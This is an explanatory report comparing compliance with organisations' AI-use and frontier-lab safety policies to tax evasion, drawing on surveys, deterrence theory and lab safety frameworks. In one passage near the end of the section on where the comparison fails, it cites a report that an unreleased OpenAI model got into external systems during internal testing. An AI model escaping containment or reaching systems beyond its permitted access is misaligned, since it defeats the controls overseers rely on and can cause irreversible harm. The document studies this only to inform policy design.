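# How to design internal AI safety policies that people follow when violations are common

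## What is the problem, and why compare it with tax evasion?

Internal AI safety policies are the rules an organisation makes for its own people about building or using artificial intelligence. The organisation also trains its staff in these rules and decides what happens to anyone who breaks them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

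Tax authorities have faced a similar problem for much longer. They also set rules that people can break in private, and since the early 1970s economists have studied who breaks them and what makes people stop. That research is useful to anyone writing an AI policy, as long as they keep in mind the differences between a tax office and an employer.

### Two families of rules

Deployers are organisations that use AI systems in their work, such as hospitals, banks or ministries. Their rules cover which AI tools staff may use, what data they may enter and when they must disclose that they used AI. Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a rule at Samsung, which in 2023 banned its staff from using generative AI tools because some of them had put confidential source code into a public chatbot.

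Most rules of this kind are softer. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. All 27 organisations blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice, but their other rules varied. A few blocked every unapproved tool, while many bought an approved assistant, usually Microsoft Copilot, and hoped staff would gradually move to it. One showed staff a warning screen about sensitive data, and another allowed exceptions if somebody formally accepted the risk.

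AI labs develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Their safety procedures cover models that could do damage themselves or help someone else do it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff must test a model for dangerous capabilities before deployment. They run models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts outgoing connections by default. Controls on unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) include approval by more than one person. Employees can report a suspected incident to a team that judges how serious it is.

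OpenAI went further in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should exist before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process. Someone other than the document's author looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then each have a veto. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically.

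A deployer's rule requires a whole workforce to refrain from something easy and useful, while a lab's procedure mostly requires a few specialist teams to finish a slow task before they can do what they want.

### Not knowing, not being able, and choosing

Some people break a rule because they do not know it exists, or do not know that it covers what they are doing. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of people who use ChatGPT for work, reports that employees generally do not know how the service processes what they type, and that company policies improve their knowledge only to some extent. What a rule covers can also change without anyone noticing. Managers in the Australian interviews complained that vendors switched on AI features inside software the company had already approved. An employee could then break the policy by using permitted data with a permitted program in a way nobody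 had assessed.

Others know the rule but can't do their job while following it. In *Shadow IT*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says employees normally turn to unapproved technology because they struggle to do a specific task with the official tools. In a survey reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs.

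Some people choose to break the rule. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of administrators who had the technical rights to install anything and added AI tools without asking for approval. Lab staff could break their own procedures in all three ways. A researcher might not realise that new software opens a route out of the sandbox. A reviewer might face more alarms than one person can clear before the deadline. A team might skip a test to meet a launch date.

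It is hard to separate employees who can't follow a rule from those who choose not to. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whose employers had banned generative AI. Three used it anyway, on personal laptops. One participant described having to leave a window, find a chat message and come back while a whole meeting waited. Another described having to either use AI "behind the scenes" and keep the job, or go without it and be slower. A strict employer would consider using AI in that situation a choice, but the employee would say they had none.

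It matters why people break a rule, because a threat of punishment works only on someone who knows the rule and has another way to get the work done. Managers in the Australian study said that most breaches came from ignorance or good intentions. They may well be right, but the evidence is mostly senior people describing what others do, and employees who get caught by their boss have good reason to claim ignorance.

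### How the problem resembles tax evasion

Income tax depends on what people declare. The tax office can check a declaration properly only if it has another source, and the best one is third-party reporting, in which someone else, such as an employer, reports the income. *Tax Compliance and Enforcement* (Slemrod, 2018) gives US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates of how noncompliance varies with this reporting. The noncompliance rate is 63% for income with little or no third-party reporting, such as earnings from self-employment, 19% for income with some reporting, and 7% for income with substantial reporting. For wages, where the employer both reports the income and withholds the tax, it is 1%.

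The same distinction applies to AI use at work. A question typed into an approved chatbot on a company laptop is like a wage, because someone else holds a record of it, while the same question typed on a private phone is like the cash a house painter takes home. Employers can see much of the use on company systems but almost none of the use on private phones, and one Australian manager pointed out that staff can always photograph their screen.

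Labs look better placed. A safety case is like a tax return in that it is written on behalf of a team with an interest in the outcome, since the team wants its training run to go ahead. But OpenAI's guidelines give auditors access to verify the safety case and require staff to preserve tamper-proof records of what the models did, which is effectively third-party reporting. According to Bu, though, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

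Checks are rare for both tax returns and AI use. The IRS's random-audit research programme covers about 13,000 tax returns a year. When Minnesota's revenue department wanted to warn some taxpayers in 1995, it promised to examine their returns "closely" and avoided the word "audit" because it had too few auditors to promise audits honestly. Several of the Australian operators had no formal monitoring of public AI tools. Others had plenty of software but too little capacity to investigate its alerts, which only count as checks once somebody has looked into them. One organisation's system for catching data leaks raised over 1,300 alerts in a month.

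Penalties are rarer still. Slemrod counts 927 people imprisoned in fiscal year 2016 for federal tax evasion unconnected with other illegal activity, when US prisons and jails held about 2.2 million adults. Fines are much more common. The Australian employers mostly preferred to respond to breaches with a conversation. Several used them as occasions for training, and one manager said the organisation had not seen enough risk to justify drastic enforcement.

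Each violation also seems harmless by itself. Tax evasion has no identifiable victim, so nobody files a complaint. A manager in the Australian study called the incidents there "real benign stuff". Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that this impression is dangerous because each breach without visible harm makes the next one look more normal, until practice has drifted far from the written rule without anyone deciding that it should.

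Finally, people are influenced by what others do. Economists use the term tax morale for the reasons people pay tax other than fear of detection and penalty, such as duty, reciprocity and social norms. Slemrod describes the political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of "contingent consenters", who pay if they trust the state to act fairly and trust others to do their part. One Australian manager estimated that "80 or 90%" of people use shadow AI. At a company like that, an employee who abstains may feel like someone who pays full tax while most others evade it. Late policies made this worse. One manager recalled that staff were already using ChatGPT when the policy arrived, and kept using it.

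### Where the comparison fails

A tax office loses money with every violation, but an employer often makes money when employees violate its AI policy. An employee who pastes a report into an unapproved chatbot finishes sooner, so the company benefits immediately but faces the risk later. Some of the Australian organisations openly tolerated shadow AI until an approved tool arrived. Similarly, a lab that rushes or skips a safety test may release its model earlier.

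So the person who is supposed to enforce the rule may quietly favour breaking it. In the *Journal of Accountancy*'s survey, 57% of employees who had put possibly sensitive information into unapproved tools said their direct manager knew. One of the blind software professionals, who sometimes has colleagues reporting to them, admitted turning "a blind eye" and expected to keep doing so as long as people used AI responsibly.

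Tax enforcement has a similar problem, which makes the comparison more useful. Slemrod cites research from Estonia, where about 20% of private-sector employees underreported their income even though employers report wages to the state. Employer and employee both saved money by agreeing to report a lower figure. Third-party reporting works when the third party gains nothing by staying silent, but a line manager with a deadline, like those employers, has a lot to gain from not reporting violations.

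Unlike a tax office, which cannot make people want to owe tax, an employer can remove the reason for a violation by buying a better tool, changing the task or extending the deadline. One Australian manager warned that staff whose employer does not supply the tools will "find a way to get" them. Supplying tools is only a partial fix, since several organisations found that people kept using public chatbots after the approved one arrived, particularly where the approved one did less. Still, when people break a rule because the job demands it, removing that reason is the obvious place to start, and the tax literature contains little guidance on how to do so.

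Employers can also dismiss people. Criminologists separate deterrence, where people comply because they risk being caught and punished, from incapacitation, which means putting offenders where they can't offend again. Slemrod notes that incapacitation hardly matters for tax evasion, because even prison doesn't stop it. In 2010, tax returns from more than 91,000 inmates claimed $758 million in fraudulent refunds. Dismissal does stop someone from breaking company rules, but fear of dismissal also gives a person who has merely used the wrong chatbot a strong reason to hide it.

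The most serious difference is that violating an AI safety policy can cause harm that nobody can repair, whereas unpaid tax is a debt. The IRS expected to eventually collect $52 billion of the yearly $458 billion gap between tax owed and tax paid on time, and a penalty can in principle make up for the delay. Slemrod argues that a sensible government would not try to eliminate evasion, any more than it would post a police officer on every street corner. The US tax system functions while collecting roughly 84% of what people owe.

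Many rules for staff at deployers could still work with a figure like that, even though a company can never recall leaked source code. A lab's containment rules could not, because a single failure may do severe harm. OpenAI's framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during internal testing in 2026. The average rate of compliance is a poor measure of whether containment rules work, so lessons from tax about raising that average apply much better to deployers than to labs.

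### Four tools, and two goals that can conflict

An organisation that wants people to follow its rules has four main tools besides changing the work itself. Monitoring means gathering information about what people do. It raises the detection probability, which is the chance that the organisation discovers a given violation and traces it to the person responsible. Sanctions are the penalties it imposes on violators, from a warning to dismissal. An amnesty is a limited period in which people can disclose past violations without the usual sanction. Legitimacy is the belief, among people bound by a rule, that its makers have the right to make it and that they apply it fairly.

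These tools interfere with each other. Slemrod reports the economist Bruno Frey's argument that punitive enforcement can crowd out the wish to comply, because people come to feel they pay taxes only because they must. But the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on legitimacy suggests that people may lose respect for a rule when enforcement is visibly weak.

The organisation has two goals: compliance, which means that people follow the rule, and honest reporting, which means that they say so when they or the systems they run have broken it. A company can have either without the other. A month with few incident reports could mean that people followed the rule or that they didn't report violations.

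Enforcing a policy can make staff less willing to report violations. In *Spotlight on shadow IT*, a 2023 post for the NCSC, Simon B advises organisations not to reprimand staff for using unapproved technology, because their colleagues will then be reluctant to mention their own. This is a practitioner's advice, given without data, but the Australian managers had reached the same view about bans. One said staff would move to personal devices, where "we can't see it at all". In September 2026 the NCSC still favoured this approach, recommending that organisations reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it, and talk openly with staff about the tools they want (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*).

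Leniency has a drawback too. If people can report any breach without ever facing consequences, they may reasonably conclude that the rule is optional, which is how the slow drift that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe starts.

Labs face the same conflict with more at stake. According to its *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic has a separate anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its safety commitments, alongside an emergency alert system and a forum for general concerns. Anonymity lets staff speak up at less personal risk. According to Bu, OpenAI's September guidelines make the leader of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in the leader's performance review. That should make leaders take safety more seriously, but it also gives them a reason to prefer that borderline events not be called incidents.

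## How common are violations, and why do people commit them?

Depending on the survey, between 20% and 70% of employees use AI against their employer's rules or without its approval. Much of that variation arises because pollsters asked about different kinds of conduct. The largest study implies that about a third of employees had broken an AI policy by the start of 2025. Some later surveys found much higher rates, but they covered narrower groups and often included conduct that no rule forbade.

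### What the surveys found

The 44% and 61% figures in the previous section come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork took place between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), and more than 32,000 of the respondents were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

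Among employees who use AI at work, 13% said they had "rarely" used it in ways that violated policies or guidelines, and 31% said they had done so "sometimes" or more often. Together they make up 44% of users, or about 32% of all employees, since 27% of employees never use AI at work. KPMG helped pay for the study, but the university team ran it independently.

*Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that 66% of office staff had used AI tools at work when they believed company policy did not permit it. This is the highest recent figure for knowing violations, and it comes from PagerDuty, which sells software for managing computer operations. Janke describes the 66% once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI, so the figure for all staff may be somewhat lower.

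Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% still did so every week. The 71% figure comes from a company's poll rather than official statistics, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC, a security agency, cited it when warning about shadow AI in September 2026.

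The lowest estimate comes from a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, covered in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.

| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries, 2024–25 | Using AI in ways that contravene policy | 44% |
| Janke, for PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff at large companies, four countries, April 2026 | Using AI they believed policy did not permit | 66% |
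| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | Using unapproved consumer AI tools | 71% |
| Journal of Accountancy, on a Cybernews survey | Over 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools the company had not formally approved | 59% |
| Help Net Security, on Lenovo's survey | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations, 2026 report | Using AI outside the IT department's control | 20–33% |

### Why the figures differ

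Employees who use unapproved AI tools often aren't breaking a rule. In the Cybernews survey, 59% used unapproved tools, but only 10% said their company strictly prohibited this. Another 23% said their company had no official policy, 16% didn't know whether it had one, and 16% said it actively encouraged unapproved AI. The 59% can therefore include people who broke no rule, and so can Microsoft's 71%. PagerDuty's question comes closer to measuring violations, although employees can be wrong about what their policy says.

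Many of the sponsors also sell a remedy for shadow AI, which doesn't make their numbers false but does give them a reason to define shadow AI broadly. Microsoft sells Copilot, the assistant that many employers approve, and its UK chief executive used the survey to argue that only "enterprise-grade AI" would do. Janke advises companies to steer staff towards platforms that offer governance and automation. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) repeats a claim by Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, that 48% of employees would keep using AI even if it were banned outright. Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders, so it is unclear how it knows what employees would do.

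Surveys also count people who have ever done something, which gives little indication of how often they do it. The clearest evidence on frequency comes from a different kind of work, answering questionnaires and doing small tasks for researchers on a platform called Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users to 712,930 pieces of work they had submitted. Of the 408, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but they used it for only 1% of submissions. The heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted work.

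Sehgal and colleagues usually could not tell whether a study had banned AI, so most of the AI use they found was not known to break any rules. Paid questionnaires also differ from office jobs, where AI may be useful all day. But if violations at work are even half as concentrated among a few people, an employer who learns that 44% of its AI users break the rules would be wrong to assume that they all do so routinely. A large group might have broken the rules once or twice while a small group breaks them constantly, and the two groups probably need different treatment.

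### Do people tell the truth in surveys?

Surveys that rely on self-reports may undercount misconduct because even anonymous respondents may want to look good, a tendency known as social desirability bias. Gillespie and colleagues warn that it may have lowered their figures. One way around this problem is a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones.

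Suppose a company randomly splits 1,000 employees into two groups of 500. Each employee sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and averages 1.9. The second group sees the same four plus "I have used AI in a way that broke company policy", and averages 2.3. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.9 in both. The extra 0.4 comes from the added statement, so about 40% of employees have broken the policy. An employee who answers "3" doesn't reveal whether they did, because any three statements could be true. If the company then asks the first group directly and only 25% say yes, it can estimate that 15% of employees have broken the policy and won't admit it.

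This anonymity makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 40% is 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 12 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the direct question. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. Anyone for whom all five statements are true would lose their anonymity by answering "5", so researchers look for harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

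Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. It produced an estimate of how many students had cheated with ChatGPT that was almost three times the estimate from direct questions. The students had reason to fear admitting it, since their university fails first offenders in the subject concerned and expels repeat offenders.

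Sehgal and colleagues found much less underreporting when they used the list method with 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a study. The list estimate was 14.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The statement covered any use of AI, allowed or not, so respondents had less to be ashamed of.

Both numbers look far too low beside the 68% in the ChatGPT histories. About 63% of the survey respondents also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If the people who shared their histories were typical of such users, at least 43% of the survey sample should have said yes (0.63 × 0.68), which is three times the list estimate. They may not have been typical, but they had submitted about 1,750 studies each on average, and someone who asked ChatGPT for help with three of them could easily forget or decide that it didn't count. A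 list experiment wouldn't correct for this, because it is designed to protect people who are afraid to answer truthfully.

Researchers can also ask people about their peers. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, about 60% said they used AI, but the students put their peers' use at about 90%. In a follow-up survey, students attributed the gap mainly to shame and to worry that others would think they couldn't do the work.

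KQED points out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. Something similar happens at work, where 47% of the AI users in the Melbourne study said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, but 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. Both figures can be accurate, because many people can see or hear about the same colleague's misuse.

The direct surveys probably understate violations, especially where admitting one feels dangerous. We don't know how large the gap is at work, so it would be a mistake to multiply an office survey's results by three because students facing expulsion underreported their cheating by that factor.

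### How often do employers punish violators?

Janke reports that 48% of employees in PagerDuty's survey who had used AI outside company policy faced formal consequences, such as warnings or disciplinary action, and 53% received informal feedback or guidance. This contradicts the idea that violators almost never face consequences. These companies sound much stricter than the Australian infrastructure operators in the previous section, whose managers mostly preferred to talk to the violator. PagerDuty's respondents all worked for companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which are more likely to have a disciplinary process for violations.

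However, the 48% is a share of people, and the chance of punishment for each violation may be far lower. Someone who breaks the policy once a week for a year and gets one warning goes unpunished about 98% of the time. An employee deciding whether to paste one more document into a chatbot will care more about the chance of punishment for that one violation.

Prolific workers who broke rules against using AI ran almost no risk of losing pay. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions with a payment decision in which a worker had used ChatGPT although the instructions prohibited AI. The researchers running those studies approved and paid for all of them. They mostly could not have noticed, because they saw only the finished answers, and half of all AI-assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers that Prolific's AI detector did not screen.

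None of these surveys singles out staff at AI labs, and PagerDuty's excluded IT and technology roles altogether.

### Tools, unclear rules and time pressure

Employees often use unapproved AI because they have no good approved alternative. In Microsoft's survey, 28% said their company didn't provide one. A more common reason, given by 41%, was that they were used to consumer tools from their private lives. Similarly, PagerDuty found that 89% of those who used AI for their jobs had first used it outside work. Buying an approved tool helps employees who lack one more than those who already prefer a consumer tool.

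Approval is also slow. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the NCSC's prediction that employees will keep adopting new services before their employers "have had time to assess them". If an organisation takes six months to review a tool, its staff will often have switched to a newer one by the time it approves the first.

Rules on AI use are often missing or unclear. In the Melbourne study, 41% of employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, 6% said it banned generative AI, 34% said it had neither, and 19% didn't know. Among AI users, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*, the NCSC blames shadow AI on unclear or overly restrictive policies and inadequate approved tools.

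Conduct such as uploading company data to public AI tools was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those without a policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. Their comparison can't settle whether clearer or stricter rules would help, because people can break an AI policy only if there is one, and some employers probably imposed a ban because their staff were already careless. It does show that a lot of risky use continues under a ban.

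There is less evidence on the wording of policies. *Chat First, Worry Later*, the survey of 224 European workers who use ChatGPT, detected no difference in how people used ChatGPT under different types of policy, but with so few respondents it could have missed a modest difference.

Time pressure may be another reason. Among employees in the Melbourne study, strain at work correlated with what the researchers call complacent use (r = 0.31), which includes relying on unchecked AI output as well as breaking policies. Strain accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in complacent use, and some of the strain may result from using AI badly. Nearly half of the employees (48%) worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI.

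Employees are tempted to break bans on AI tools because the tools save them time. Respondents to Microsoft's survey who used AI assistants estimated that they saved 7.75 hours a week. That figure may be too high, since people are bad at estimating time savings and Microsoft has an interest in the result. But even if the true saving is half that, an employee who obeys a ban loses about half a working day every week, while the company gets most of the benefit.

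### The bosses do it too

Employees may break the written rule with their manager's approval, and the manager's rule is then the one they work under. According to the Journal of Accountancy, most of the employees in the Cybernews survey who had shared possibly sensitive information with unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of such tools. Human Resources Director cites a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 69% of presidents and top executives were comfortable with staff using unsanctioned AI.

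Senior people also seem to break the rules more often. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools, against 59% of respondents overall. Teramind reports that 69% of top executives put speed before security when using AI, compared with 37% of frontline staff, though these figures come from the same report with the puzzling sample.

The Melbourne data show a similar but weaker pattern. People with high incomes were the most likely to use AI inappropriately or complacently (70%) and were also more likely to break policies. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. Income explained only about 3% of the variation in policy-breaking, so seniority has a small influence. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that high earners may trust AI too much, may have formed their habits before any guidelines existed, or may feel that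 their seniority entitles them to decide for themselves.

A similar explanation might account for why employees with AI training were more likely to misuse AI (63%) than those without it (46%), even though they checked its output more often. The study can't show that training caused the difference. Still, a company should not assume that teaching people to use AI well also teaches them to follow its policy.

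Staff notice what their leaders do. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leadership than to everyone else. Even among senior leaders, who might be expected to deny this, 78% agreed.

### Excuses, and people who have no choice

People who break a rule usually still want to think of themselves as decent. In 1957 the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza used the term "neutralization" for the excuses that make this possible, such as "nobody got hurt", "I had no choice" or "the people who made the rule are worse". In 2010 Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance applied the idea to workplace computer-security policies and found that such excuses helped predict which employees intended to violate the policies.

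Employees can easily find excuses for using shadow AI. A manager who calls incidents "real benign stuff" is telling staff that nobody got hurt. Employees who believe that leaders ignore the rules can dismiss those leaders as hypocrites. In PagerDuty's survey, 72% of office staff thought they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team responsible for managing it, so they can easily dismiss a ban as written by people who don't understand the job.

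Some of these beliefs are correct, which is a problem for any policy that treats them as mere rationalisation. For example, the team that approves AI tools may know less about a designer's work than the designer does. If so, telling staff to stop making excuses will only annoy them.

The justification "I had no choice" is the hardest to judge. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* reports interviews with 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, about half of them totally blind. Some used AI secretly despite a ban. Many standard programming tools work badly with screen readers, the programs that speak the contents of a screen aloud. Before AI, these professionals often had to ask a sighted colleague for help or build their own tools, sometimes outside working hours. Generative AI let them do more by themselves, so a ban that only inconveniences sighted programmers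 could leave blind programmers unable to keep up.

The employer also has more reason to worry in their case, because they were more vulnerable than sighted colleagues to AI's false statements and had to check its output meticulously. But many countries require employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, and an employer could approve a specific tool for one employee, along with a way to check its output. To ask for that, the employee has to explain the disability and perhaps admit to having used AI already. If the company makes employees afraid to have this conversation, they will use AI on a secret laptop instead.

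### The penalty for admitting it

Some people hide AI use that breaks no rule. In the Melbourne study, 61% of AI users had avoided revealing their use, while 44% had contravened a policy. Even if every violator also hid their use, that leaves 17% of users who hid it but reported no violation. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) reports a similar rate from a smaller survey, in which 112 of 180 AI chatbot users (62%) had kept some of their use secret.

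Some employees hide their AI use because they fear what their colleagues will think. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* warns employers that staff may see using AI as cheating, or may not want to look lazy or less capable. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. On those tasks, people most want credit for their own skill, and employers would most like to know that AI was involved.

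Experiments suggest that the fear is justified. Employment Hero, an employment software company, summarises a 2025 Duke University study by Reif, Larrick and Soll with more than 4,400 participants. The study found that colleagues judged employees who used AI to be lazier and less competent, and that managers who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire candidates who did.

Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes a similar experiment from March and April 2026. 961 full-time US knowledge workers judged the same email, a summary of a business proposal, so the quality of the writing could not explain differences in their verdicts. Atlassian, which sells software for teams, concluded that honesty about using AI gets people labelled as lazy. The stigma was weaker, but still present, when the sender said they had used AI to help the team. Participants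 judged a stranger by one email, so the penalty may be smaller in established teams, where people already know how competent their colleagues are.

Employees who hide their AI use risk a warning if anyone finds out, but disclosing it slightly harms their reputation every time. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than disclose it and risk hearing that it wasn't allowed. A manager can promise not to punish people for disclosing, but can't guarantee that their teammates won't think less of them.

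Atlassian recommends that leaders use AI visibly, so that using it stops looking like a shortcut. The advice is plausible, but at companies like those in the Cybernews survey, many leaders would first have to admit that they had been using unapproved tools.

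## What does deterrence theory predict when almost nobody is punished?

When an employer punishes almost nobody, deterrence theory predicts that almost everyone who gains from breaking a rule will break it. It also predicts that widespread violation can sustain itself, because each violator lowers the others' chance of being punished. Tax data show that people comply more often than the simplest version of the theory predicts, but the theory helps explain why the same amount of enforcement can control violations in one workplace and be useless in another.

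### The break-even rule

The modern theory began with the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Offenders can have the same motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts.

For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this gives a simple rule. They break the rule if

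b > p × s

where b is what the violation is worth to them, p is the detection probability and s is what the sanction would cost them.

Suppose an employee saves $50 of effort by pasting a report into an unapproved chatbot, and the company catches one such violation in 1,000. Obeying is then the better choice only if the sanction costs the employee more than $50,000 ($50 ÷ 0.001). Dismissal might cost someone that much, but few managers would dismiss a person over a violation that saved an hour. If managers also let off half the people they catch, the required sanction doubles to $100,000.

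Some employers punish more than one in 1,000 violations. The employee in the previous section who got one warning for a year of weekly violations had about a one in 52 chance of being warned each time. The warning would deter them if it cost them more than $2,600, counting embarrassment and any damage to their career. A cost that high is plausible for an ambitious employee at a strict company, but less so where a breach leads to a friendly conversation.

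Threatening a harsher penalty takes fewer staff than catching more violations, but it may also make punishment less likely. Becker points out that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Managers can similarly choose not to report a breach, and employees facing dismissal will hide their violations more carefully.

### Adding risk aversion

Most people dislike large risks, so a small chance of losing $50,000 bothers them more than a certain loss of $50. Becker's full model allows for this by using utility, a measure of how much an amount of money matters to a person. In the symbols used above, an employee breaks the rule if

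p × U(w − s) + (1 − p) × U(w) > U(w − b)

The employee ends up with w if they break the rule and get away with it, w − s if they are caught, and w − b if they obey. U converts each amount into utility. If every dollar matters equally, the formula reduces to b > p × s. For a risk-averse person, each dollar matters more when they have fewer.

Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone indifferent to risk. Most estimates lie between 1 and 2, according to *A review of tax deterrence and tax morale* by Ramirez-Zamudio, López-Pérez and Abanto-Aranda. If the employee in the example has $100,000 and a coefficient of 2, the sanction needed to deter them falls from $50,000 to about $33,000, which is still far more than most managers would impose.

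In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to income tax. Their taxpayer chooses how much income to report in order to maximise

(1 − p) × U(W − θX) + p × U(W − θX − µ(W − X))

W is the taxpayer's true income, which the tax office doesn't know, and X is the income they report. θ is the tax rate, and p is the chance of an audit, which in this model always reveals the true income. µ is the amount the taxpayer must pay on each unreported dollar after an audit, including the tax.

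In this model, people hide at least some income whenever pµ < θ, where p is the chance of an audit, µ is the penalty rate on hidden income, and θ is the tax rate. This is the break-even rule for a single hidden dollar, with θ as the benefit and µ as the sanction. If the tax rate is 20% and an audited evader pays 40% of the hidden income, hiding $1,000 saves $200 and risks a $400 penalty. With a 1% chance of an audit, the expected penalty is $4. The tax office would have to audit half of all taxpayers to remove the expected gain from hiding income.

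The condition doesn't depend on the utility function U. The theory predicts that cautious people will hide less than bold ones but still hide something, because risk aversion hardly matters when the stakes are small. Most violations of a deployer's AI policy also have small stakes, so a company can't count on its staff's caution to make up for rare detection.

### Why people pay more tax than the model predicts

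The main objection to this model is that it predicts far more tax evasion than occurs. In 2018 data from eight countries that Ramirez-Zamudio and colleagues collected, tax offices audited between 0.2% of registered taxpayers (Mexico) and 10% (Colombia). The expected penalty was far below the tax rate in all eight, so the model predicts that everyone would hide income. But estimated evasion was 10% in the United States, 8% in Japan and under 1% in Sweden. Colombia, which audited the most, also had the most evasion at 34%, perhaps partly because widespread evasion leads a tax office to audit more.

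Even if the deterrence model assumes that people are risk-averse, it can't easily explain why Americans pay as much tax as they do. Ramirez-Zamudio and colleagues describe a 1992 calibration by the economist James Alm and others, who asked how risk-averse Americans would have to be to pay that much. A risk-aversion coefficient of 3 implied that people would comply only 13% of the time. A coefficient of 10 gave 71%, which is still below the roughly 84% of tax that Americans actually pay. Someone with a coefficient of 10 would refuse a coin toss that might cost them a tenth of everything they have, however much they could win, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

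The best reply is that p should be the chance of detection, not the audit rate. Slemrod notes that in most countries the chance of detection is close to 100% for wages, because employers report them. It is much lower for self-employment income, though it rises with the amount hidden. Someone with several sources of income would start by hiding whichever is hardest to detect. This fits the IRS figures in the first section, where noncompliance rose as third-party reporting fell.

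The reply explains a lot but not everything. People still declare more than a third of the income that the tax office can hardly see. Some may overestimate the risk, and others pay out of tax morale. Similarly, the Prolific workers in the previous section rarely used ChatGPT for their submissions, although those who broke bans on AI all got paid. Low risk alone clearly didn't make AI use routine, though many workers may have found ChatGPT of little use for those submissions.

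A deployer's chance of detecting violations of the same rule can therefore vary by device. Deterrence can do a lot to reduce AI use on company laptops, provided that somebody reads the logs, but almost nothing to reduce it on private phones.

### How common violations protect each other

So far p has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on how many other people are breaking the rule, because investigators have limited time.

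A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees and can investigate 20 violations a month. Each violator breaks the rule once a month and gains $50, and each investigation ends in a sanction that costs the violator $400. Deterrence then requires at least a 12.5% chance of being caught (50 ÷ 400). Twenty investigations a month can provide that chance for up to 160 violators, so deterrence fails when there are more.

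| Violators per month | Detection probability | Expected cost of a $50 violation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | $160 |
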